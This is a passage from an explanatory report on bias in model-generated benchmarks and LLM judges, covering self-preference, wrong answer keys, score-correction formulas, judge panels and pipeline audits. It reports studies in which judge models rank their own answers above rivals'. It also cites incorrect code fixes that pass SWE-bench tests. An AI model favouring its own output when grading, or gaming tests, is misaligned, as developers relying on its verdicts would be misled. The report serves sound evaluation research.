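The three benchmarks give consistent rankings if you leave out each builder's result on its own benchmark. GPT-4.1 narrowly beats Claude on Gemini's benchmark, Gemini beats Claude on GPT-4.1's, and Gemini beats GPT-4.1 on Claude's. These results suggest the order Gemini, GPT-4.1, Claude, yet Claude comes first on its own benchmark by the largest margin of the three.

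The formula somewhat overstates each model's gain, because the rivals' benchmarks are biased too. Suppose three equally good models each build a benchmark that ranks its builder first, with no ties. A fair average rank would be 2, so each model has gained one place. But the rivals' benchmarks rank it 2.5 on average, so the formula gives 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, a gain of 1.5 places.

To separate the two roles, Xu and colleagues also graded the generated texts with MetricX-QE, a translation-scoring program unrelated to the three models. In another test, the models graded translations of human-written texts.

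| The model's role | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Did both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models showed more bias when they both wrote and graded than when they only wrote, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. But only Claude showed more bias when it did both than when it only graded, while Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed slightly less. The human-written texts were different, so the comparison is rough, but grading seems to be the larger source of bias here.

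It is less clear why writing the texts helps. A model may avoid text it can't translate, and the models' texts were easier to translate when they also had to write a reference translation. But the bias remained when they wrote only the text. For Bemba, it was about as large as before, at −0.515 for Gemini, −0.253 for GPT-4.1 and −0.763 for Claude.

Another possible explanation is that a model is better at translating its own broken text. About 22% of Gemini's Aymara and Bemba texts were full of repeated phrases. One text about mobile phones repeated a single word more than 50 times, and Gemini translated it as an ordinary sentence. But this can explain only a little of the bias. The published percentages imply that Gemini removed the repetition from 12 of its 89 broken texts, while GPT-4.1 did so for 8 of them and Claude for 5. None of Claude's own texts had this problem.

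### Choosing more varied texts

Xu and colleagues think the main cause is that each model repeats its own wording habits. They measured this with chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short sequences of characters two texts share. For each text, they found the five most similar texts from the same model, averaged their five scores, and then averaged the results over all the texts. They did the same with the five most similar texts from each of the other models.

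In Bemba, GPT-4.1's texts scored 37.8 for similarity to each other but only about 32 for similarity to Gemini's and Claude's texts, even though each text had its own topic. Gemini's and Claude's texts were also more similar to texts from the same model than to texts from the other models. This pattern mostly disappeared in English.

The researchers then tested whether more varied texts would reduce the bias. From each model's 200 texts in Aymara and in Bemba, they chose the 50 most similar to the rest, the 50 least similar, and 50 at random. MetricX-QE graded the translations, so these figures reflect only the bias from writing the texts.

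| Texts kept | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 most similar | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| 50 at random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| 50 least similar | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |

This is the clearest case of a similarity filter making a benchmark fairer. All three models had significantly less bias on the least similar texts than on the most similar ones. Claude's reduction is the largest in these figures, although the paper describes it as more modest. Random texts are a fairer baseline for a developer, since nobody would deliberately keep the most repetitive ones. Against that baseline, the filter removed just under a fifth of the bias for Gemini and GPT-4.1.

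The filter was sensitive to wording, which is a weakness in a duplicate filter but was useful here because the problem was repeated wording. It also discarded three quarters of the texts, much more than most similarity thresholds remove.

Using the least similar texts helped much less when the generator also graded the translations, because more varied texts can't correct a judge's preference for its own translations. Compared with random texts, they reduced Gemini's bias from −0.342 to −0.250, but Claude's only from −0.616 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's was slightly larger.

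### Wrong keys as a source of bias

When a benchmark has answer keys, they may be the main source of bias. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, generate benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding. They divided each model's accuracy on its own benchmark by the average accuracy of a reference group, then subtracted the same ratio for a human-written benchmark. The difference is the model's self-bias, and a positive value means the benchmark favours the model that generated it. For example, a model that scores 66% on its own benchmark when the group averages 60% has a ratio of 1.10. If it is exactly average on the human-written benchmark, its ratio there is 1.00 and its self-bias is 0.10.

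The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Yuan and colleagues then let each model supply only one part of a benchmark at a time.

| What the model supplied | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the wording of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Only the content of the questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the keys to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
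| Everything | 0.103 | 0.058 |

The keys made up 67% of the sum of the three separate effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. These percentages are only a rough guide because the three effects overlap, adding up to more than the total effect. To isolate the content of the questions, the researchers also had another model, o3-mini, reword them and write the keys in place of people.

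The problem is probably smaller with current generators. o3-mini marked about 12% of the keys in the generated mathematics benchmarks as wrong. In the random samples from FLAME, experts found 3 wrong keys in 202, which would limit what the generator could gain from wrong keys to about 1.5 points. The gain could be much larger in a benchmark of very hard questions, where generators make more mistakes and a difficulty filter concentrates them.

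Yuan and colleagues tried to remove the bias in several steps. The generators pooled their lists of topics, paraphrased one another's questions, and rechecked their answer keys against the other models' answers and reasoning. Finally, the researchers mixed questions from several generators into one benchmark, giving more weight to generators whose own benchmarks scored models much as the mixture did.

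The table shows the results for mathematics. The last column gives the correlation between models' scores on the generated benchmark and their scores on the human-written one.

| Benchmark | Self-bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One generator, no changes | 0.121 | 0.79 |
| Shared topics, paraphrased questions and revised keys | 0.100 | 0.84 |
| The same, mixed equally across generators | 0.022 | 0.92 |
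| The same, mixed with weights | 0.014 | 0.94 |

Across three subjects and two generation methods, the full procedure reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to about 0.01 and raised the correlation from 0.655 to 0.833. It used about 30% more tokens.

Most of the reduction in self-bias came from mixing questions from different generators, and dilution explains much of that reduction. If three generators each supply a third of the questions, a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033. With seven generators supplying equal shares, it should fall to about 0.014. In a test of equal mixing, the measured values were 0.031 and 0.008. The weights made only a small further difference.

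Wrong keys were the largest source of bias, but revising the keys on its own reduced the self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111, probably because most of the wrong keys remained. With the whole procedure, the share of correct keys rose from 87.7% to 89.2%. The generator made the final decision on its own key, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's keys got slightly worse.

### What happens to the other models

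Self-bias matters less if it changes only the builder's place in the ranking. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether that is the case, using a generated benchmark that ranks models by how well they judge conversations. Each item is a pair of conversations about the same document, and the generator plants a flaw in one turn of one of them. The model under test must pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw.

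GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the original items. Tang and colleagues then generated a second set with Claude Opus 4.7 and tested the same 21 models on it. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. GPT-5.5 apparently still checked the new items, so its advantage on the original set probably came mainly from having written it.

The other 19 models stayed in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979. The published figures imply that only 8 of their 171 pairs changed order and that no model moved more than four places. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first both times. The 19 included other models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the advantage can't have extended far beyond the generators to other models from the same companies.

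The second set had only 107 usable items, compared with 652 in the first, and several models near the top had similar scores, so the exact ranks of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on the second set are uncertain. A small sample should also make the order of the other 19 models less stable. Their results on the two sets were still highly correlated, which is good evidence that the choice of generator had little effect on their order.

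Xu and colleagues found something similar when their three models each built a benchmark to compare Gemma3-27B, Mistral-Large and Qwen3-32B. All three benchmarks ranked the models in that order. The paper attributes this agreement to the large gap in quality between the builders and the models they ranked. It may matter just as much that none of the ranked models had built a benchmark.

A generated benchmark can be fairly reliable for comparing models that had no part in building it, but it is much less suitable for comparing the model that generated it with competitors, which is often the comparison a developer wants.

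### Do current judges still prefer their own answers?

Newer models still have this preference, at least when they rank open-ended answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, used an existing set of 620 questions that practising US doctors had asked on OpenEvidence, an online medical platform. Eight models from four families answered each question, and each model then ranked all eight anonymous answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The difference ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

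A bias of this size can change which model comes first. The eight judges together ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with an average rank of 1.89, and GPT-5.6 Terra second, with 3.37. But Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing ones, which gives it an average rank of 1 + 7 × 0.063 = 1.44 in its own rankings. No other model could have done better there, so a developer who used Terra as the only judge would have concluded that Terra was the best model.

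Terra graded harshly in general, but it graded its own answers less harshly than its competitors' answers. Its scores alone would have hidden this bias, because it still gave its own answers 0.75 points less, on a five-point scale, than the other judges gave them. Comparing ranks avoids this problem.

The bias doesn't seem to depend on telling the judges which model wrote an answer. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the names, the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. *The Quiet Bundling*, a study of coding agents, likewise found no meaningful evidence that the agents gave higher grades to code labelled as their own company's work. Hiding names from a judge is therefore unlikely to remove the bias.

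Part of the preference may be consistency. A model presumably answers a medical question in the way it considers best, so it should rate that kind of answer highly. This is harmless if the model is right about what makes a good answer. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their results can't show whether a judge or its competitors had the better view of what makes a good answer.

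A judge model's preference for its own output is more likely to be a mistake on tasks that people still do better. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A judge that preferred its own output to an employee's on such tasks would usually be wrong.

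More capable models don't seem to favour their own output less. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues found that self-preference did not fall with capability and sometimes rose. In the medical study, too, the size of the bias did not follow the quality of the models' answers.

A judge from the same family as the solver may be nearly as biased as the solver itself. Ansari and colleagues found that judges placed their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, and the paper says the analysis can't separate self-preference from family preference. Combining the average with the figure of 1.22 suggests that, compared with judges from other families, a judge placed its own answer roughly 1.4 places higher and the answer from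 its family's other model roughly 1.15 places higher. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges that handle images as well as text, also found signs that judges favour models from their own family.

The effect varies in strength between tasks. In a test with short stories, *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly.

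### When the advantage is large

In the translation tests, self-bias varied greatly with the language of the source texts. When the models wrote texts in Bemba for translation into English, self-bias was −0.59 for Gemini, −0.20 for GPT-4.1 and −0.62 for Claude. When they wrote in English for translation into Bemba, it was −0.15, 0.10 and 0.14 respectively. This fits the finding that the models' English texts were more varied and had fewer distinctive patterns.

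The results for open-ended chat prompts are less consistent. Gemini's bias grew from −0.02 with English prompts to −0.39 with Bemba ones, and Claude's grew from about zero to −0.18. But GPT-4.1's was about −0.2 in both languages, so using English prompts doesn't guarantee a fair benchmark.

Very easy tasks can hide the bias. In Chinese-to-English translation, all three models scored close to the highest score their judge gave, but each still came first on its own benchmark, by between 0.001 and 0.05 points on the six-point scale. Differences that small are weak evidence of better quality, but a ranking based on them would still favour the model that built the benchmark.

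A large gap in ability preserves the correct ranking only if it exceeds the bias. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept first place in *RankJudge* whichever model wrote the items, but Terra's preference for its own answers was strong enough to overcome Claude Opus 5's wide lead. The bias therefore matters most among models with similar scores, which are usually the ones a new benchmark is meant to separate.

Grading answers with a program reduces the bias only if the answer keys are also reliable. A program that compares numbers is unaffected by a model's style, but the mathematics benchmarks in the study by Yuan and colleagues still had a self-bias of about 0.10, mostly because the generators had written the keys. Checking the keys independently, for example by differentiating a proposed integral, removes that source of bias too. The remaining bias comes from the generator's choice of questions and wording,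 which had much smaller effects in that study.

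## How can these errors be measured and corrected?

A developer can estimate a judge's two error rates from a sample of verdicts that people have labeled, then use those rates to correct a model's overall score. The correction doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong, and it can't restore questions that a filter deleted. Fixing those problems requires changing the pipeline.

### Correcting a score

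The correction uses two terms from medical testing. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is 1 minus the false acceptance rate. The observed score is the share of all answers that the judge accepts. It includes some wrong answers and misses some right ones, so

observed score = true accuracy × sensitivity + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true accuracy gives

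true accuracy = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 gives a model a score of 0.80. The corrected score is 0.70 / 0.85, or about 0.82. The judge in the first section's invented example had the same error rates and gave a score of 18.5% on hard questions when the true figure was 10%. The formula corrects that score to 10%.

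The denominator is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. If the judge's error rates are the same for two models, the measured gap between them is the true gap multiplied by J. With a J of 0.85, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models and add a confidence interval. Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates from a calibration set, which is a sample of answers that both people and the judge have graded. The squared standard error of the corrected score is approximately

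[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² a(1 − a)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the observed score on n answers, θ is the corrected score, a is the sensitivity estimated from m₁ right answers, and b is the specificity estimated from m₀ wrong ones.

For a score of 0.80 on 1,000 answers, with another 200 randomly chosen answers labelled, the 95% margin is about 4.8 points either way. The correction moved the score by only 2.4 points, so it makes little difference here. On the hard questions, the correction is 8.5 points and the margin is 5.6. Correction matters more there because the true accuracy is far from 67%, where this judge's two kinds of error cancel out.

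Lee and colleagues also suggest how to divide the labels between right and wrong answers. They start with a pilot of about 10 of each and then aim for

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − b) / (1 − a))

With 200 labels, this gives about 148 right and 52 wrong answers when the score is 0.80, and 28 right and 172 wrong when it is 0.185. A random sample would have a fairly similar mix, so the advice is most useful to a developer who would otherwise label equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

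One of their examples needs about 200 labels for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the case is unusually favourable. The observed score is 0.3 and the judge's specificity is 0.7, so the corrected score is 0, and the interval is narrow partly because it can't extend below 0. With the same judge and an observed score of 0.5, the formula gives an interval about 21 points wide.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction on real data by estimating how often people preferred each of six models' answers on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous answers. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were similarly wide, at 18 to 27 points, which is too wide to separate models with similar results.

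### How many human labels can a judge save?

People could instead grade a random sample of answers and ignore the judge. With 200 labels and a true accuracy of 82%, the margin of error would be 5.3 points, barely worse than the corrected judge's 4.8. Lee and colleagues calculate that a corrected judge with equal sensitivity and specificity is better only if both are above about 85%, even in the most favourable case, where the model being graded is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

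Prediction-powered inference often makes better use of the same labels. It takes the judge's score on the large set and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labelled sample. If the judge accepts 80% of the large set and 160 of the 200 labelled answers, and people accept 165 of those 200, the estimate is 0.80 + (165 − 160)/200 = 0.825.

A refined version, PPI++, gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative. With a very poor judge, it relies almost entirely on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that even the basic version has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen formula in large samples, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of those under evaluation. Their formulas give these margins for the example with a score of 0.80:

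| Method | 95% margin with 200 human labels |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | ±5.3 points |
| Rogan–Gladen formula | ±4.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.2 points |
| PPI++ | ±3.6 points |

Without a judge, people would have to label about 440 answers to match PPI++, so the judge saves a little over half of the work. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings they measured in practice were smaller than that. The judge in the table can save more than half because it grades about 94% of answers correctly, while the model answers only 82% correctly.

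A judge with a reliable answer key can be much more accurate than the solver, so this limit matters most for judges without one. It is a serious obstacle for a developer who wants a judge to check answer keys written by the strongest available generator.

Unlike the older formula, prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in the labelled sample and the large set. This assumption can fail because the error depends on the share of answers that are right. If a developer calibrates the example judge on the easier questions, where it scores the model 2.4 points too low, and applies that correction to the hard ones, the estimate rises from 18.5% to 20.9%, further from the true 10%.

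The Rogan–Gladen formula needs only the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the calibration sample as in the data being graded. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed that the formula tolerates a different mix of right and wrong answers, using a test that varied the share of right answers in the calibration sample. The formula's average bias stayed below 0.7 points, while the average bias of the paper's own method, which needs a similar mix in both sets, reached 14 points in either direction.

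### When correction makes a comparison worse

Estimating a judge's error rates once and using them to correct every model's score can make a comparison worse. Suppose two solvers are both right 80% of the time, but the judge accepts 95% of one's right answers and only 90% of the other's, perhaps because the second uses unusual notation. If the judge rejects 90% of wrong answers from both, their scores are 78% and 74%. Correcting both with the first solver's rates gives 80% and 75.3%, so the false gap grows from 4 points to 4.7. Omni-Judge's uneven errors on Olympiad problems show that a judge's error rates can differ enough between solvers for this to matter.

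Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case. He compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was truly 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
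| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and the problem was not visible in its interval. With a second judge, the corrected estimate also had the wrong sign, at −21.8 points. PPI++ gave the correct sign but overestimated Gemma's lead.

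Mistral Large graded very poorly, with a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A failure this large is unlikely with a judge like Qwen3-14B, which had a J of about 0.83 in an earlier test where it had an answer key. A developer who checked J for each model would have seen the problem in biology. But in mathematics the two J values were not significantly different, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

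Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between these values, with confidence intervals. The mathematics result suggests that developers should also label answers from every model in a close comparison. If the judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates and correcting the score separately for each length group, then averaging the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a similar option for another correction method. Each extra group needs its own labels.

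All these methods correct scores on the questions that remain after filtering. In the earlier 1,000-question example, the agreement filter kept only 2 of the 95 truly hard questions. A perfect correction would give the solver's exact accuracy on the surviving 815 questions, but a user couldn't learn how the solver does on the 93 hard questions that were removed unless the developer had saved them.

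### Second judges and panels

A developer can run a cheap judge on every answer and use a stronger one only where a mistake seems likely. On the Olympiad problems, Omni-Judge was usually wrong when it disagreed with GPT-5 mini, so a stronger judge would probably grade most of those disputed answers correctly.

Finding every disagreement between graders requires grading each answer twice, so some projects recheck only the rejected answers. In a training experiment cited by Gupta and Joshi, a small judge model rechecked only the answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. This improved the trained models' results by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. But the number of wrong answers the judge accepted was not reported.

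Rechecking rejected answers suits a difficulty filter, because the filter keeps the questions whose answers the judge rejected. In the 1,000-question example, it kept 185 questions, including 43 for which the judge had marked a right answer wrong. If a second judge overturned those 43 rejections and no others, the share of truly hard questions would rise from 50% to 65%. The 49 questions with wrong answer keys would remain and would make up 35% of the benchmark.

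Another option is a majority vote by several judges. This works well when the judges make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine leading models from seven companies on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of 1,000 pairs was the majority choice of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes as

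effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Dividing by the design effect for near-duplicate questions works the same way. With r = 0.391, nine judges provide 9 / 4.13 = 2.18 effective votes, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could provide more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. More elaborate ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, except for one unstable method that did better on one dataset and worse on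 another.

Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people often disagreed about them too. But ambiguity can't fully explain the errors, because the panel had only 1.99 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the labels are more clear-cut. The judges had no answer key for any of the tasks, and a good one would probably prevent many of their shared mistakes.

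A panel can still be useful because identifying the best judge requires human labels, and the panel scored higher on the first dataset than the nine judges' average of about 67.5%. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels with 21 combinations of models and prompts, which provided only about 2.6 effective votes but together outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Kohli found a much smaller difference between within-family and cross-family correlations, and the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies.

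The voting rule matters when most judges share a bias. AICET's *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations* describes a test in which 14 models judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but under 25% of the invalid. Majority voting reduced the largest error in the estimated quality of any model's feedback only from 17.6 to 14.8 points. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected reduced it to 2.8 points, and a regression that used human labels for five models' feedback reduced it to 1.2.

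The four-vote rule worked because these judges were lenient. With strict judges, it would reject even more correct answers. Developers therefore need some human labels to choose a voting rule, and labeling for the regression took about 200 hours.

### Adjusting for the length of a judgement

Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, use regression to try to remove one bias from a judge model. Their system, BenchMaker, generates benchmarks, and o3-mini scores how likely each answer key is to be correct. They first tested o3-mini on MATH, a human-written benchmark whose keys they assumed were all correct. The model tended to give lower scores to harder and longer questions, and to questions on which it wrote a longer judgement, but the correlations were weak, with none stronger than about −0.11. Question difficulty and question length had no significant effect once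 the researchers controlled for judgement length.

They concluded that hard questions lead to longer judgements, in which the judge is more likely to make a mistake. They therefore compare generators with the regression

score = generator effect + c × judgement length + error

The generator effect is the corrected score, scaled so that a human-written benchmark gets 1. As written, the regression uses one average score per generator and also estimates one effect per generator, which leaves no data for estimating c. Presumably, Yuan and colleagues fitted it to individual questions.

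The adjustment can also remove a real difference. Hard questions probably have more wrong keys, and if they also lead to longer judgements, the regression will treat some of those wrong keys as judge bias. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found a similar problem with answer length. Adjusting for length helped when length was unrelated to quality, but on a set of summaries where people tended to prefer longer ones, it made the judge worse at finding the best summaries.

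BenchMaker's regression is therefore safest when a human check has shown that errors in the answer keys don't become more common as judgements get longer. It also corrects only a generator's average, so it can't help a filter decide which questions to keep. To check individual keys, BenchMaker has the generator answer its own question several times. If the most common answer differs from the key, the generator compares the two solutions and chooses one. This can catch careless mistakes, but not ones the generator makes consistently.

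### Answers that a program can check

Running code or checking a formal proof avoids many of a judge model's errors, but a program tests only what its author specified. Gupta and Joshi cite an attack on SWE-bench Verified in which, for 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an incorrect fix was found that passed the tests. Adding model-written tests doesn't reliably solve this. In the same work, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote to repair the checks were defective and rejected the reference fix.

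Proof checkers such as Lean are much stricter than judge models. If Lean accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match the original question. For instance, a statement with contradictory assumptions is easy to prove because anything follows from a contradiction. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five formal benchmarks that reported 4,833 issues, including statements that were trivially true and others that no one could prove. One system that automatically translated answers into formal statements before proving them had a precision of 84.5%.

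A script can verify a question's calculation without checking whether its wording is clear, as FLAME's roulette question shows. A script can confirm that a standard deviation of $5,000 implies 396 tables. The calculation uses a bell curve to approximate the chance of a loss, which gives 2.28%, while an exact calculation for 396 tables gives about 2.0%. A solver therefore needs to know that the question intends the approximation, and a person or a judge model still has to check that the wording makes this clear.

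### Letting a judge decide which pairs are duplicates

Similarity filters can also use a second check. In two-stage deduplication, an embedding comparison flags possible duplicates, and a judge model then decides whether each pair is a duplicate. The similarity threshold can be low because a false match in the first stage adds a model call instead of removing a question.

Xin tested a policy of this kind for removing benchmark questions from training data. A judge labelled many of the search's candidate pairs as the same problem, a variant, a different problem, or a case where the training problem covers the benchmark question. The policy removed exact matches, pairs labelled as the same problem, and pairs where the judge found that the training problem covers the benchmark question. Fixed rules decided the pairs without a verdict.

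| Measure | Calibration pairs | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, leaving out uncertain pairs | 95.5% | 98.1% |
| Precision, counting uncertain pairs as errors | 81.2% | 94.5% |
| Recall among candidate pairs | 98.5% | 98.2% |

This is much better than any similarity threshold Xin tested. However, the 81.2% missed the study's target of 90%, and the recall excludes duplicates that the search failed to propose. Only 6 of the 80 training items that Xin checked individually were removals under this policy. None of the six was a confirmed mistake and one was uncertain, but even six clearly correct removals would be consistent with a false removal rate of up to 39%.

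Xin's policy keeps variants with changed numbers, which a benchmark developer may not want. The judge labels variants separately, so the developer can decide later whether to delete them or score them as a group.

Using embeddings to select the 10 nearest neighbours of each of FLAME's 1,854 questions would keep the judge's workload manageable, at no more than 18,540 pairs, or about 1% of the 1.7 million possible. Xin's policy wrongly flagged about 0.2% of the candidate pairs that were not contamination. At that rate, the judge would make about 40 false matches, or possibly more, because questions from the same chapter are probably harder to tell apart.

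### Auditing a pipeline

To measure both kinds of judge error, people need to label a random sample of the answers the judge accepted and another of those it rejected. They should then weight the two samples to reflect how many answers the judge accepted and rejected overall.

Suppose a judge accepted 1,800 answers and rejected 200, and people label 150 answers from each group. They find 6 of the accepted answers wrong and 60 of the rejected ones right. Scaling these counts up to the full groups gives the following estimates.

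| | Answer is right | Answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 1,728 | 72 |
| Judge rejected | 80 | 120 |

The false acceptance rate is 72 / 192, or 37.5%, and the false rejection rate is 80 / 1,808, or 4.4%. Without the weights, the rates calculated from the 300 labels would be 6% and 29%, and a lenient judge would look strict. The false acceptance rate is quite uncertain because it depends on only six wrong answers in the accepted sample. Given the sampling error in that count alone, the rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 56%.

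Reviewers should decide whether each answer is right before they see the answer key or the judge's verdict. They can then record wrong keys separately from grading errors. The answers should come from the solvers that the benchmark will compare, and hard questions need enough labels to estimate their error rates separately. Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the checker's version and settings, since these can change its error rates.

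To measure the similarity filter's errors, reviewers should label a random sample of deleted questions alongside the kept questions they matched. As in Xin's study, they should not see the similarity scores, and they should check all of a question's matches before counting its removal as a mistake. To find missed duplicates, reviewers also need a sample of the questions the filter kept. They can compare each one with its nearest neighbours by embedding, and with some other questions on the same topic in case the embeddings missed a duplicate.

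Checking rejected questions takes expert time, but there can be few of them. FLAME's verifier and filter together removed 159 questions. FLAME's experts needed 24 minutes per question, so checking them all at that rate would take about 64 hours. It would probably take less, because recognising a duplicate is usually quicker than solving a problem.
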